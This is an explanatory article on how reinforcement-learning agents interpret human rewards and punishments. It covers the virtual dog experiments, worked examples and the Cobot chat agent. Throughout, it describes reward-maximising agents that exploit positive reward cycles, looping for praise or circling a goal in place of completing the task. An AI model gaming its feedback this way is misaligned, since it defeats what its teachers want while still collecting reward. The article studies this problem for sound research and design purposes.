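# Why reinforcement-learning agents misread rewards and punishments from non-expert teachers

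## What a learning agent can take a reward or punishment to mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much numerical reward as possible. Usually an engineer writes the rule that sets the reward. Researchers have also let ordinary people give rewards by pressing a button, moving a slider or praising a robot while it works. Most of these people are non-expert teachers, who know what the learner should do but not how its learning algorithm works.

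Non-expert teachers mostly use a reward to say "that was right" and a punishment to say "that was wrong". A standard reinforcement-learning program searches for the behaviour that collects the most total reward over time, which can differ from the behaviour the teacher had in mind. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) presents both interpretations as mathematical models of a learner, so that researchers can calculate where they predict different behaviour.

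### States, actions and return

Textbooks call the learner an agent and use "environment" for everything it interacts with. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this interaction as a series of time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its current situation, the state, and picks one of the available actions. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

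A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state (or, more generally, a probability for each action). "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can-collecting robot. The target policy is the one a teacher wants the agent to learn.

The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

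In this formula, r₁ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₂ the reward for the action after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after r₁ counts as about 0.35; at γ = 0.99, it counts as about 0.90. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and counts only the immediate reward. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks.

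An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a final state, such as the exit of a maze, and the agent then starts afresh. A continuing task has no such end, so reward keeps counting however long the agent runs. Without discounting, the return in a continuing task could be infinite. Sutton and Barto treat the two cases alike by modelling the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero. An agent that maximises return must therefore weigh finishing a task against all the reward it could still collect by not finishing.

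To compare actions, many algorithms estimate an action value, Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A common algorithm, Q-learning, starts from a guess and corrects it after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

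where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term with γ carries reward backwards in time. An action that earned nothing, or even a punishment, ends up with a high value if it leads to a state with rewards within reach. The agent must also explore, that is, now and then try an action other than the one with the highest current estimate. Otherwise it would never discover that a neglected action was better.

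### Evaluative feedback, demonstrations, instructions and programmed rewards

Evaluative feedback is a signal of approval or disapproval that a person gives after seeing what a learner did. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting in which the trainer does not perform the task but watches the agent and responds at once to each decision. The paper compares the trainer to a sports coach, who often could not match the athlete's performance but can still say useful things about it. In a demonstration, the person must perform the task, and the agent learns from the recorded actions. An instruction tells the learner which action to take next. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones.

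A programmed reward differs from all of these in that an engineer fixes the rule beforehand and can work out, at least in principle, which behaviour it favours. Sutton and Barto say the reward should convey to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces while losing the game. Someone who says "good dog" when the dog is halfway down the garden path is going against this advice, because the praise is for how the dog is doing the task. This is a sensible thing to say to a dog, and it becomes a problem only if an algorithm uses the number standing for the praise as it would use a programmed reward.

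The system's designer decides what happens to the number. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person's feedback always needs translating before a learning algorithm can use it. Treating a click as a reward of 1 is one such translation, but it is easy to overlook because the people who built the algorithm and the people who click the button both use the word "reward".

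### The reward reading and the communicative reading

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, illustrate the difference with a two-year-old who uses the toilet for the first time and gets candy from delighted parents. A child who treats the candy as a reward concludes that the toilet is a good way to get candy, while a child who treats it as communication concludes that using the toilet must be correct, because the parents would not otherwise have given the candy.

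The reward reading treats feedback as a quantity to be added up over time and maximised. A learner built on it, a reward-maximising learner, gives each action the value

Q(s, a) = f₀ + max E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

and in every state takes the action with the largest value. The symbol f₀ stands for the feedback on the present action and f₁, f₂ and so on for the feedback on later ones. E means the expected value, and the maximum runs over all the policies that the learner could follow from then on. This is the ordinary return, with a person's feedback in place of the programmed reward.

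The communicative reading treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants done. An action-signalling learner infers the target policy from it. It considers many possible target policies and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how probable each is after a history h of actions and feedback:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × …

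Here π\* is a candidate for the target policy and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π\*) is the probability the learner gave the candidate before any feedback. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, the probability that the teacher would respond in this way to this action if the teacher wanted π\*. In each state, the learner then takes the action with the highest total probability across all the candidates.

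The likelihood encodes assumptions about how the teacher gives feedback. Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* uses a simple model in which the teacher rewards an action that matches the target policy, punishes one that does not, and occasionally gives no response in either case. Ho and colleagues use a graded model in which a larger reward is stronger evidence and a response of zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. Neither model has a discount factor. The learner may learn more from future feedback, but expecting that feedback does not make an action any better.

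The two readings lead to the same choice when the learner takes only one action. If the teacher wants it to press a particular lever once, the lever that earns the most reward is also the one the teacher approves of, so an observer could not tell from the result which reading the learner was using. The readings also agree when γ = 0, because Q(s, a) then equals f₀, the feedback on the present action. This is why several researchers have tried myopic learning as a remedy. When actions form a sequence and γ is above 0, an action also determines what feedback the learner can get next, so the learner's choice can depend on which reading it uses.

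Ho and colleagues describe a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house and keep off the flowerbeds. The owner gives Fido a biscuit for every move along the path towards the house. Fido learns the route if he takes the biscuits as signs of which moves are right. But if he tries to get as many biscuits as possible, he does better by walking up and down the path forever than by going indoors, because after each unrewarded walk away from the house he can earn more biscuits by walking back. A loop of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward is called a positive reward cycle, and people who trained virtual dogs produced such cycles.

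### Three cells and a door

We can work the sums in full on a smaller path than Fido's. Three cells stand in a row and lead to a door. The learner starts in cell 1 and moves one cell at a time, forward or back, except that it can only go forward from cell 1. Going forward from cell 3 takes it through the door and ends the task. The teacher wants the learner to walk straight through, and gives +1 for each step forward, including the step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back.

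Take a reward-maximising learner in cell 3 with γ = 0.9. Going through the door brings it 1 and nothing afterwards. Stepping back to cell 2 brings −0.5, but the learner can then return to cell 3 for a reward of 1, which counts as 0.9 because it comes one step later. The trip is therefore worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and at the end of it the learner is where it was before, with the door still in front of it. It can make the trip again. Each trip takes two steps and so counts 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as the one before it:

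0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.81² × 0.4 + … = 0.4/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.11

From cell 3, shuttling forever is worth about 2.11 and entering is worth 1. From the start in cell 1, the target policy is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while walking to cell 3 and then shuttling is worth about 3.61.

This can happen even after successful training. Suppose the learner has learned the target policy and estimates its values correctly, at 1 for entering the door from cell 3 and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for being in cell 2. Exploration will sooner or later make it step back from cell 3. The step brings −0.5 and leads to a cell worth 1.9, so Q-learning moves its estimate for stepping back towards −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21, which is already more than the 1 for entering the door. With further practice the estimate climbs towards 2.11. A teacher would see the learner abandon a task it had mastered, although the feedback had stayed the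 same.

Whether the learner shuttles depends on how far ahead it looks. For any discount factor γ below 1, shuttling from cell 3 has a value of (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Value of shuttling for ever | Value of entering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1 | Enter |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Enter |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1 | Enter |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 1 | Shuttle |
| 0.99 | 24.62 | 1 | Shuttle |

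The best choice switches from the door to the loop where (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²) = 1, at γ of about 0.82. Between 0.5 and 0.82 the loop brings a net gain, but it is worth less than the door. The formal definition in Ho and colleagues therefore requires more than a net gain. The loop must depart from the target policy and be worth more, after discounting, than following that policy. They prove that a fixed pattern of feedback containing such a cycle cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximising learner, because the learner settles on whatever policy has the highest value, and by definition the cycle has a higher value than the target.

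A larger reward at the door would fix this, but the reward needed grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If every other step forward still earns 1, the door's reward must be more than about 2.11 at γ = 0.9, which a teacher might well offer, and more than about 24.6 at γ = 0.99. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a case with no discounting in which the reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gets more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal.

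Engineers have made the same mistake with programmed rewards. Klassen quotes a 1998 account by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal. They rewarded the rider for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Changing the penalty works better than changing the prize. If the teacher takes away 1 for each step back instead of 0.5, a trip back and forth is worth −1 + γ, which is below zero for every γ under 1, and the cycle is gone. At γ = 0.9, any penalty above 0.71 would do. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the general theory. A designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and can then add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. These bonuses leave the best policy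 unchanged, because the agent loses whatever it gained from a rise in potential when the potential falls again. A reward of 1 forward and a penalty of 1 back fit this pattern exactly when γ = 1 and the potential rises by 1 per cell.

The theorem protects only a goal that some other reward already defines. When a human teacher's feedback is the only reward, there is no such goal to protect, and at γ = 1 the balanced feedback gives every route that ends at the door the same total, 3, however long the learner takes.

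The teacher could also stop rewarding the steps on the way and reward only going through the door. Entering would also be best again at γ = 0.9 if each step used up energy worth more than about 0.12. A time limit might not be enough. With five steps allowed and no discounting, walking straight through earns 3, while going back and forth once before entering earns 3.5.

### The same feedback as evidence

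An action-signalling learner on the same row of cells has to work out which move the teacher wants in each of cells 2 and 3 (cell 1 offers no choice), so there are four candidate policies. One of them is the shuttling policy, which moves forward in cell 2 and back in cell 3. Suppose the learner starts by giving each candidate a probability of one quarter.

The learner walks from cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3 and receives +1 for the second step. Under Ho's simple likelihood, a teacher never rewards a wrong action, so the probability of both candidates with "back" in cell 2 drops to zero, and the other two rise to one half each. The learner then goes through the door and receives another +1. This rules out "back" in cell 3, so after one walk only the target policy is left.

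Real teachers make mistakes, and the graded likelihood in Ho and colleagues allows for them. It gives feedback f a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−λf)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(λf)) if it was wrong, where λ is how consistent the learner expects the teacher to be. With λ = 2, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds that an action is correct by about 7.4, and a punishment of 0.5 divides them by about 2.7. After the same walk, the learner assigns a probability of 0.88 to "forward" in each of the two cells, 0.78 to the target policy as a whole, and about 0.10 to the shuttling policy.

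If this learner steps back from cell 3 before it has ever tried the door, it receives −0.5. Because only two moves are available, evidence against going back is evidence for going forward, so the learner's probability that the teacher wants it to go forward from there rises from 0.5 to 0.73. After a second such step, the probability is 0.88. At γ = 0.9, the reward-maximising learner makes a net gain of 0.4 from each trip back and forth, while the action-signalling learner treats the same feedback as a further reason to use the door. Doubling the penalty to 1 would make this probability rise faster.

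These conclusions depend on what the learner assumes about the teacher. A teacher might also give +1 for stepping back, because the learner was at least still in the row. After one step in each direction, the evidence about cell 3 would then cancel out and the learner would be back at even odds.

Feedback that works for a reward-maximising learner can also give an action-signalling learner too little information, as Ho and colleagues show on a larger grid. If the teacher on the three-cell row gives +1 for reaching the door and no response to anything else, the reward-maximising learner has no cycle to exploit, and discounting makes walking straight to the door its best policy. The action-signalling learner learns what to do in cell 3, but in cell 2 it still considers forward and back equally likely to be right, because a response of zero is no evidence either way.

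## The virtual dog experiments: people reward each correct step, and reward-maximising learners go in circles

A teacher on the three-cell row could avoid the trap by rewarding the learner only for reaching the door, or by punishing each step back severely enough. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this unprompted. They recruited more than 700 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to train virtual dogs or a virtual child. Most rewarded correct steps along the way so freely that a reward-maximising learner could collect more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task.

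### The garden and its loops

The dog moves around a grid of nine tiles. It starts at the bottom left, and the teacher wants it to reach the house at the top right without stepping into the garden.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| path | path | house |
| path | garden | garden |
| path (start) | garden | garden |

The target policy takes the dog from the start to the house in four moves: up, up, right, right. After each move, the teacher responds on a scale from −1 to 1 with five marks: a mild shock at −1, "Bad dog" at −0.5, doing nothing at 0, "Good dog!" at 0.5 and a few treats at 1. The instructions describe the scale as balanced, so each negative response is as bad for the dog as the matching positive response is good.

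Suppose a teacher gives 0.5 for every correct move, including any move out of the garden and back onto the path, −0.5 for every wrong move, and 1 for entering the house. A dog on the tile next to the house can go in and collect 1. It can also step down into the garden for −0.5, then go left, up and right for 0.5 each, returning to the same tile. At γ = 0.9, repeating this four-step loop forever is worth about 2.09, more than the 1 for entering the house. Walking back and forth on the path would gain the dog nothing, because the punishment for the step back cancels the reward for the step forward. Going through the garden takes it back to an earlier part of the path with only one punished move.

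A teacher who means feedback as an incentive has a reason to avoid positive reward cycles, while one who means it as a comment on each move does not. If people create these cycles and leave them in place, that counts against the idea that they are setting incentives for a reward-maximiser. The argument also assumes that the teacher believes the dog cares about later feedback as well as the next response.

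### Feedback on single moves

In Experiment 1a, 39 people each responded to 24 dogs of different colours. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every tile and direction. The colours made clear that these were separate dogs with no shared history.

Afterwards, 35 of the 39 participants said they thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. In their first account of the experiment, in 2015, Ho and colleagues calculated that if a scolding counts as −0.5 and a praise as 0.5, only a dog with γ above 0.79 would have this preference. So most participants thought a dog would give some weight to future rewards. They agreed less about shocks. Sixteen thought a dog would prefer a shock followed by a treat to nothing, sixteen thought it would prefer nothing, and seven saw no difference.

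Ho and colleagues used these answers to check five loops by each participant's own standard, without assuming a discount factor. A walk back and forth on the path counted as a positive reward cycle if the person had responded positively to both moves. A longer loop through the garden counted if the person had given, for example, two scoldings and four praises along it, and had also said that a dog would like that combination. By this test, 36 of the 39 people had produced at least one positive reward cycle. The result was similar in a purely numerical test with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where the feedback of 38 people would have led a reward-maximising dog back to a tile it had already visited.

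The researchers had also picked out one loop in advance: up, up, right, down, down, left. A teacher who comments on each move would reward four of these six steps and punish two. On average, the participants' feedback for the loop came to +1.20. (The 2015 account also gives a figure of 36 out of 39, but there it is the number of people whose feedback on this particular loop came to a net reward.)

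The researchers then grouped participants by how similar their feedback was. The 15 people in the action-signalling group rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 used a strategy that neither hypothesis had predicted, which Ho and colleagues call state-training. These teachers judged the tile the dog stepped onto, so they rewarded it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight people fell into smaller groups. The 2015 analysis, which measured similarity differently, put 17 people in each of the two large groups and found that only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that followed the reward-maximising pattern.

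State-training creates an even easier loop, because the dog can collect praise in both directions. With a reward of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.9, walking up and down the path forever earns a discounted total of 5. Most of these teachers had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing in their own words what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the route later. They may also have assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden and would generalise from one path tile to the next.

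Under either explanation, the teacher is communicating something through feedback, but not what the action-signalling learner expects. That learner would take praise for a step away from the house as evidence that the teacher wanted the step. About two-fifths of the participants therefore taught in a way that fits neither model well. The experiment supports the general claim that people communicate through rewards more strongly than the specific claim that they report whether each move matches the target policy.

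A possible flaw in Experiment 1a was that its scale mixed standard incentives, such as shocks and treats, with verbal feedback, such as "Good dog!" Participants might have used the two ends of the scale for one purpose and the middle for another. Experiment 1b repeated the procedure with 80 new people. Half could shock, tap, rub or give a biscuit, and the other half could only scold or praise, mildly or strongly. The labels made no detectable difference. With physical rewards and punishments, 36 of 40 people produced a positive cycle, compared with 35 of 40 with words. In related experiments, described in *Punishment*, people expected a costless punishment to work as well as a costly one if it carried a message.

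### A dog that improves

Someone teaching by incentives might reward every step at first and stop once the dog had got going. Single moves by 24 different dogs could not reveal such a plan, so in Experiment 2a, 37 people each trained one dog over eight "game days".

The dog followed a fixed script, so its moves were the same for every participant whatever feedback they gave. It chose wrongly at every step on the first two days, made fewer and fewer mistakes over the next three, and performed perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-step loop. The participants did not notice that their feedback had no effect, and on average rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5.

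Rewards for correct steps on the path fell by about 0.03 a day but were still about 0.65 on the last day. The six-step loop earned the dog +0.67 on average, roughly half as much as in Experiment 1a. Of the 37 teachers, 24 gave a net reward for the loop.

Experiment 2b gave 41 new people more time to withdraw their rewards. The dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row and walked the loop on day 12. By then the average reward for the loop was +0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Rewards for correct steps had fallen further, to about 0.43. In the thesis that first reported this experiment, Ho adds that 21 of the 41 teachers still gave a net reward for the loop, and that only three stopped rewarding the dog altogether during its perfect days.

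This result weakens the case against the reward reading, though perhaps not by much. The dog walked only one loop on day 12, and Ho and colleagues point out that others may still have given a net reward. The four-step loop probably did, because it has one reward and one punishment fewer than the six-step loop. If correct steps earned about 0.43 and the six-step loop totalled near zero, its two punishments must have been larger than 0.43, so the four-step loop's total would have been higher. A teacher who was deliberately removing loops could also have made their totals negative, whereas these teachers let the total drift towards zero.

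The decline is also hard to explain under the communicative reading, at least in its simple form. A move that was correct on day 5 is just as correct on day 12, so a teacher who only reported correctness would have no reason to give weaker feedback for it later. The 2015 account states that its model does not explain the decline. The teachers were clearly tracking the dog's progress, because their daily ratings of its ability correlated at about 0.95 with how often it actually chose correctly. Their feedback seems to have depended on that progress as well as on the move, and some learning algorithms are designed for feedback of this kind.

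In Ho's thesis, people with experience of real dogs were not consistently better teachers. In Experiment 1, people with more experience of dogs gave slightly larger net rewards for the loop. In Experiment 2a, dog owners gave much larger net rewards than non-owners (+1.16 against +0.44). In Experiment 2b, people who had trained dogs reduced their rewards more steadily than the rest. Ho took the Experiment 1 result as a sign that the tendency is innate, but 39 people are too few to show that experience makes no difference, and the later results conflict.

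### Teaching six different learners

The learners in Experiment 3 did respond to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran the experiment three times, with 180 people each time. The dogs in Experiment 3a departed from their learned policy on 20% of moves to explore, while those in Experiment 3b never explored. In Experiment 3c the learner was Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor and keep off the white carpet. Alex explored as much as the dogs in 3a. Training lasted ten game days of up to ten moves each, so a learner could complete the six-step loop and still walk to the goal on the same day.

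Each participant taught one of six learners. Four of them maximised reward:

- Two were model-free. They used a form of Q-learning and had no map of the garden.
- Two were model-based. They had a correct map, recorded what each move had earned, and worked out the most rewarding plan afresh after every response.

Both types had a neutral version, which initially estimated the reward for untried moves as zero, and an optimistic version, which initially estimated it as high and so tended to try those moves.

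The remaining two were action-signalling learners that used the graded likelihood, which allows for a teacher's mistakes. One began by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, where a policy is a choice of one move on each of the eight tiles outside the house. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile had a fixed reward of −1, 0 or 1.

Ho and colleagues also ran simulations to check that ten days were enough to teach these learners. They programmed two kinds of teacher and ran each 1,000 times with every learner. The incentive teacher gave a high reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards, but nothing for correct steps along the way. All six learners eventually learned the target policy from this teacher. The signalling teacher also rewarded each correct step, and it worked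 mainly with the two action-signalling learners.

The incentive teacher succeeded with action-signalling learners because it also punished wrong moves; they could not have learned the earlier moves from a reward at the goal alone. On each path tile, every move except the correct one leads backwards or into the garden, so once the teacher has punished those moves, only the correct one is left. A person who taught this way could have trained any of the six learners without knowing which one it was.

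By the last four days, people had taught all six learners to keep mostly to the path, and in Experiments 3a and 3c the researchers found no difference between the learners in this respect. To measure whether a learner also reached the goal, the researchers counted a day as a success if it got there in fewer than seven moves. (They could not require four, because a dog that makes 20% of its moves at random gets four correct moves in a row on only 41% of days, even if it has learned the task perfectly.) In all three experiments, people succeeded more often with action-signalling learners than with reward-maximising ones, and the gap widened as training went on.

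Ho's thesis describes an earlier run of the experiment that used exploring dogs and recorded what they did on the tile next to the house. By the end, the action-signalling learners entered the house 80% of the time, the most that their exploration allowed. The model-free learner entered about half the time. Entering never became the model-based learner's dominant choice. Some dogs turned back along the path and others went round through the garden, and both routes led to more praise.

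The table shows how much the type of reward-maximiser mattered in a run with dogs that never explored. It gives the number of teachers whose dog had at least one perfect day, meaning the dog walked to the house in four moves.

| Learner | Teachers with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signalling, all policies equally likely | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signalling, 398 policies | 26 of 28 |
| Model-free, neutral | 26 of 30 |
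| Model-based, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Model-based, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Model-free, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

The neutral model-free dog did almost as well as the action-signalling dogs. When it first receives praise for a step along the path, its estimate for that step rises above the zero it assigns to everything untried. It therefore repeats the step, receives praise for the next one, and learns a route to the house. Unless it explores, it may never discover that a loop through the garden would bring more reward. Ho and colleagues describe such learners as stuck, and say they perform the task because they do a worse job of maximising reward.

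Optimism removes this protection, because an optimistic dog keeps trying other moves until it lowers its estimates of their value, and some of those moves lead into a loop. A map removes it faster, because a model-based dog can calculate the value of a loop as soon as it knows what the steps earn. In Experiments 3a and 3b, people had less success training model-based learners than model-free ones, and less success with optimistic learners than with neutral ones. Improving the optimiser, which would normally improve performance, made ordinary teachers' feedback less effective.

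Both action-signalling learners treated feedback as a message, but the one restricted to 398 policies learned more slowly because it started with a poor guess about what the message was likely to be. It initially assumed that a reward on the path meant the path tiles were valuable in themselves, and it needed further feedback to learn that only the house mattered.

### Whether teachers changed their approach

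On average, teachers kept rewarding correct steps even after watching a dog turn back at the door day after day. In Experiment 3a, the rewards for correct steps on the path differed by only about 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1, between reward-maximising and action-signalling learners. Model-based dogs, which exploited loops best, received slightly higher rewards than model-free ones. In Experiment 3b, teachers gave reward-maximising dogs somewhat higher rewards for the steps nearest the house, and in 3c there was no detectable difference.

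In the thesis, Ho had reached the more hopeful conclusion that teachers do change strategy if the learner's behaviour is regular enough for them to see what it is trying to achieve. After the run with non-exploring dogs, several participants wrote that they had realised the dog was trying to get more rewards out of them and had adjusted their feedback. Ho also looked at the teachers whose dogs had at least one perfect day. Before that day, those with reward-maximising dogs had lowered their rewards along the path until looping no longer gave the dog a net reward.

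Both findings can be true. The thesis covered only teachers who succeeded, and success with a reward-maximising dog usually requires removing the loops, so this group was bound to contain the people who had done so. Some of the fall in rewards may also have been the gradual decline seen in Experiment 2, where nobody had a loop to fix. The 2019 analysis included all the teachers and found no general adjustment. Together, the findings suggest that some people can work out what a reward-maximising learner is doing, provided it does not also behave randomly, but that a designer cannot count on the average user to do so within ten short sessions.

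### How much the cycles prove

Ho and colleagues designed the garden to produce this conflict. They say that a reasonable way of signalling correct moves in this task creates a positive reward cycle. The experiments, which all used the same map, therefore show what people do where such a cycle is possible, but not how often such cycles arise outside the laboratory. The researchers leave open whether parents create reward cycles that their children exploit.

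A more serious difficulty is that people who create cycles may not be trying to communicate. Suppose a teacher believes that a reward simply strengthens whatever the dog has just done, and that the dog never plans ahead. This teacher would also praise each correct step and see no danger in a loop, so the feedback would look exactly like a message about correctness. The questions about what a dog would like only partly answer this objection, because a participant can think that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, and still doubt that it would walk back through the garden to get them. The experiments rule out most teachers having had a far-sighted reward-maximiser in mind, which is enough to show that such a learner will misread them, but they are less decisive about what the teachers did have in mind.

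Participants may also have assumed that the virtual dog was like a real one, which gets tired and may want to go indoors. The learners had no rewards except the teacher's, so walking carried no penalty. Nobody told the participants this, or how the learner used their feedback, and the experiments did not test whether an explanation would have helped.

The two readings of feedback, as incentive and as message, are less separate than the models make them. Ho and colleagues note that praise can mean "correct" and a shock "incorrect" only because praise is pleasant and a shock is not. If the signals were arbitrary, people could just as easily agree that a shock meant "well done", which is hard to imagine. A teacher may well intend a treat as both an incentive and a message, and the researchers expect that people mix the two in many settings.

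The results also make it puzzling that real dogs and children, who are good at pursuing rewards, learn from ordinary people. Ho and colleagues infer that dogs and children probably understand feedback as communication, since otherwise people would be very bad at teaching them. But the experiments included no real dogs or children, and a learner that was short-sighted or tired easily would also escape the loops.

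Later research has mostly built on the finding. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) repeats that learners often pick up cycles that bring unlimited reward without completing the task. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) started from the finding and asked how people decide what feedback to give. Their study used a new task and was not an independent check, since Cushman had also worked on the dog experiments.

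The 243 participants had to guide a learner to one object out of 64. The objects varied in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern, each with two possible values. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1 point. Participants could respond only on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". As in the garden, people rewarded progress that earned no extra points, giving more positive feedback when the learner went from an object with no correct features to an object with one.

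The learner was a program that had chosen the correct shape twice and the correct colour once in its first three turns. On the fourth turn it always picked an object with two correct features, but which two depended on the version of the program. On a scale from −2 to 2, teachers gave an average of −0.27 when the learner kept the correct shape and added a new correct feature, −0.93 when it kept only the colour and added a new correct feature, and −1.32 when it dropped both for two new correct features. All three choices were equally close to the target, so the teachers must have been responding to the learner's earlier choices.

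Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers prefer to build on what they and the learner have already established, even though the learner with two new features had made the more informative choice. This finding favours the view that feedback is communication over the view that people merely strengthen whatever deserves strengthening. It also undermines the simplest action-signalling model, in which feedback depends only on whether the current action is correct. Sarin and Cushman caution, however, that the early features were always shape and colour, which may be easier to notice than the others.

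A study by a separate research group suggests that teachers also differ in what they give credit for. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only valid group of three among 12 cards. It could come close by picking some of the right cards or by picking cards that satisfied some of the game's rules. Nine people's scores depended only on the number of right cards, seven people's only on the rules, and the other 20 people's on both.

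The researchers then used a simple statistical model of each person's scoring to train a learning program in simulation. Some of these sensible strategies taught the program significantly better than others, and people who knew more about machine learning had no advantage. The game has no loops to exploit, so it does not test the dog result, but people's strategies varied in the same kind of way as in the split between action-signalling and state-training. A program that treated every score as a measure of how well the robot followed the rules would misread the scores from the nine people who were counting cards.

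## Cobot: a chat-room agent whose satisfied users stopped rewarding it

The teachers in the dog experiments gave smaller rewards for correct steps as their dog improved. Researchers at AT&T Labs had seen a similar decline outside the laboratory in 2000, when they let users of an online chat community reward and punish a program named Cobot. Its average reward fell over five months, even though it was learning what its most enthusiastic trainers wanted.

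### Nine things to say in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that opened in 1990. Its users type commands to talk, move around the rooms of an imaginary mansion, and hug, poke or comfort one another. Cobot arrived in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to others. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, answered questions about them, and made crude conversation.

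On 10 May 2000 the researchers gave Cobot the ability to speak up unprompted, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describe. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent;
- say that it wanted to discuss sports, or that it wanted to discuss politics (two actions);
- quote a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe* (two actions);
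- start a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in (two actions, one using a noun from recent conversation and one a verb phrase);
- comment on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet";
- introduce two users whom it had never seen interact.

Anyone could respond with the command "reward" or "punish", which gave Cobot a positive or negative number. Cobot also counted some of LambdaMOO's ordinary gestures, including a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment.

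Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward its actions would bring from that person. It then acted on a mixture of the policies for the users present. Isbell and colleagues chose this design for three reasons. Users clearly differed in what they liked, and a single learner would have had to discover that for itself. Tracking the presence of some 250 people in one model would also have slowed learning so much that users might have lost interest. Finally, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than everyone else, and did not want them to control what everyone in the room heard.

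To combine rewards from different users, they refer to Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Shelton argues that one person's rewards are not comparable with another's, so someone who usually gives rewards twice as large should not get twice the influence. His algorithm gives each person present an equal say. In one of his simulations, two people each reward the agent for going round a different loop. An agent that adds up their rewards picks one loop and never visits the other, while Shelton's agent divides its time between them. His method therefore uses rewards to find out what each person prefers instead of adding them together, but it still tries to maximize each person's average reward.

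### Hugs for something else

Cobot credited every reward or punishment to whichever of the nine actions it had taken last. But it also answered questions and returned hugs, and it did not tell users which behaviours their feedback could change. A user who hugged it for a funny answer could therefore reinforce a roll call from three minutes earlier. Isbell and colleagues treat such feedback as a source of noise.

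Cobot had many opportunities to credit its learned actions with hugs meant for something else. It took 63,123 of these actions in 153 days, or one about every three and a half minutes. Something happened in its presence roughly every 12 seconds, so an average of about 17 events came between one learned action and the next. If stray hugs were spread evenly across all nine actions, they would only make a user's preferences harder to learn. They would do more harm if some actions got people talking to Cobot more than others did, because those actions would be credited with more of the hugs that people meant for its conversation.

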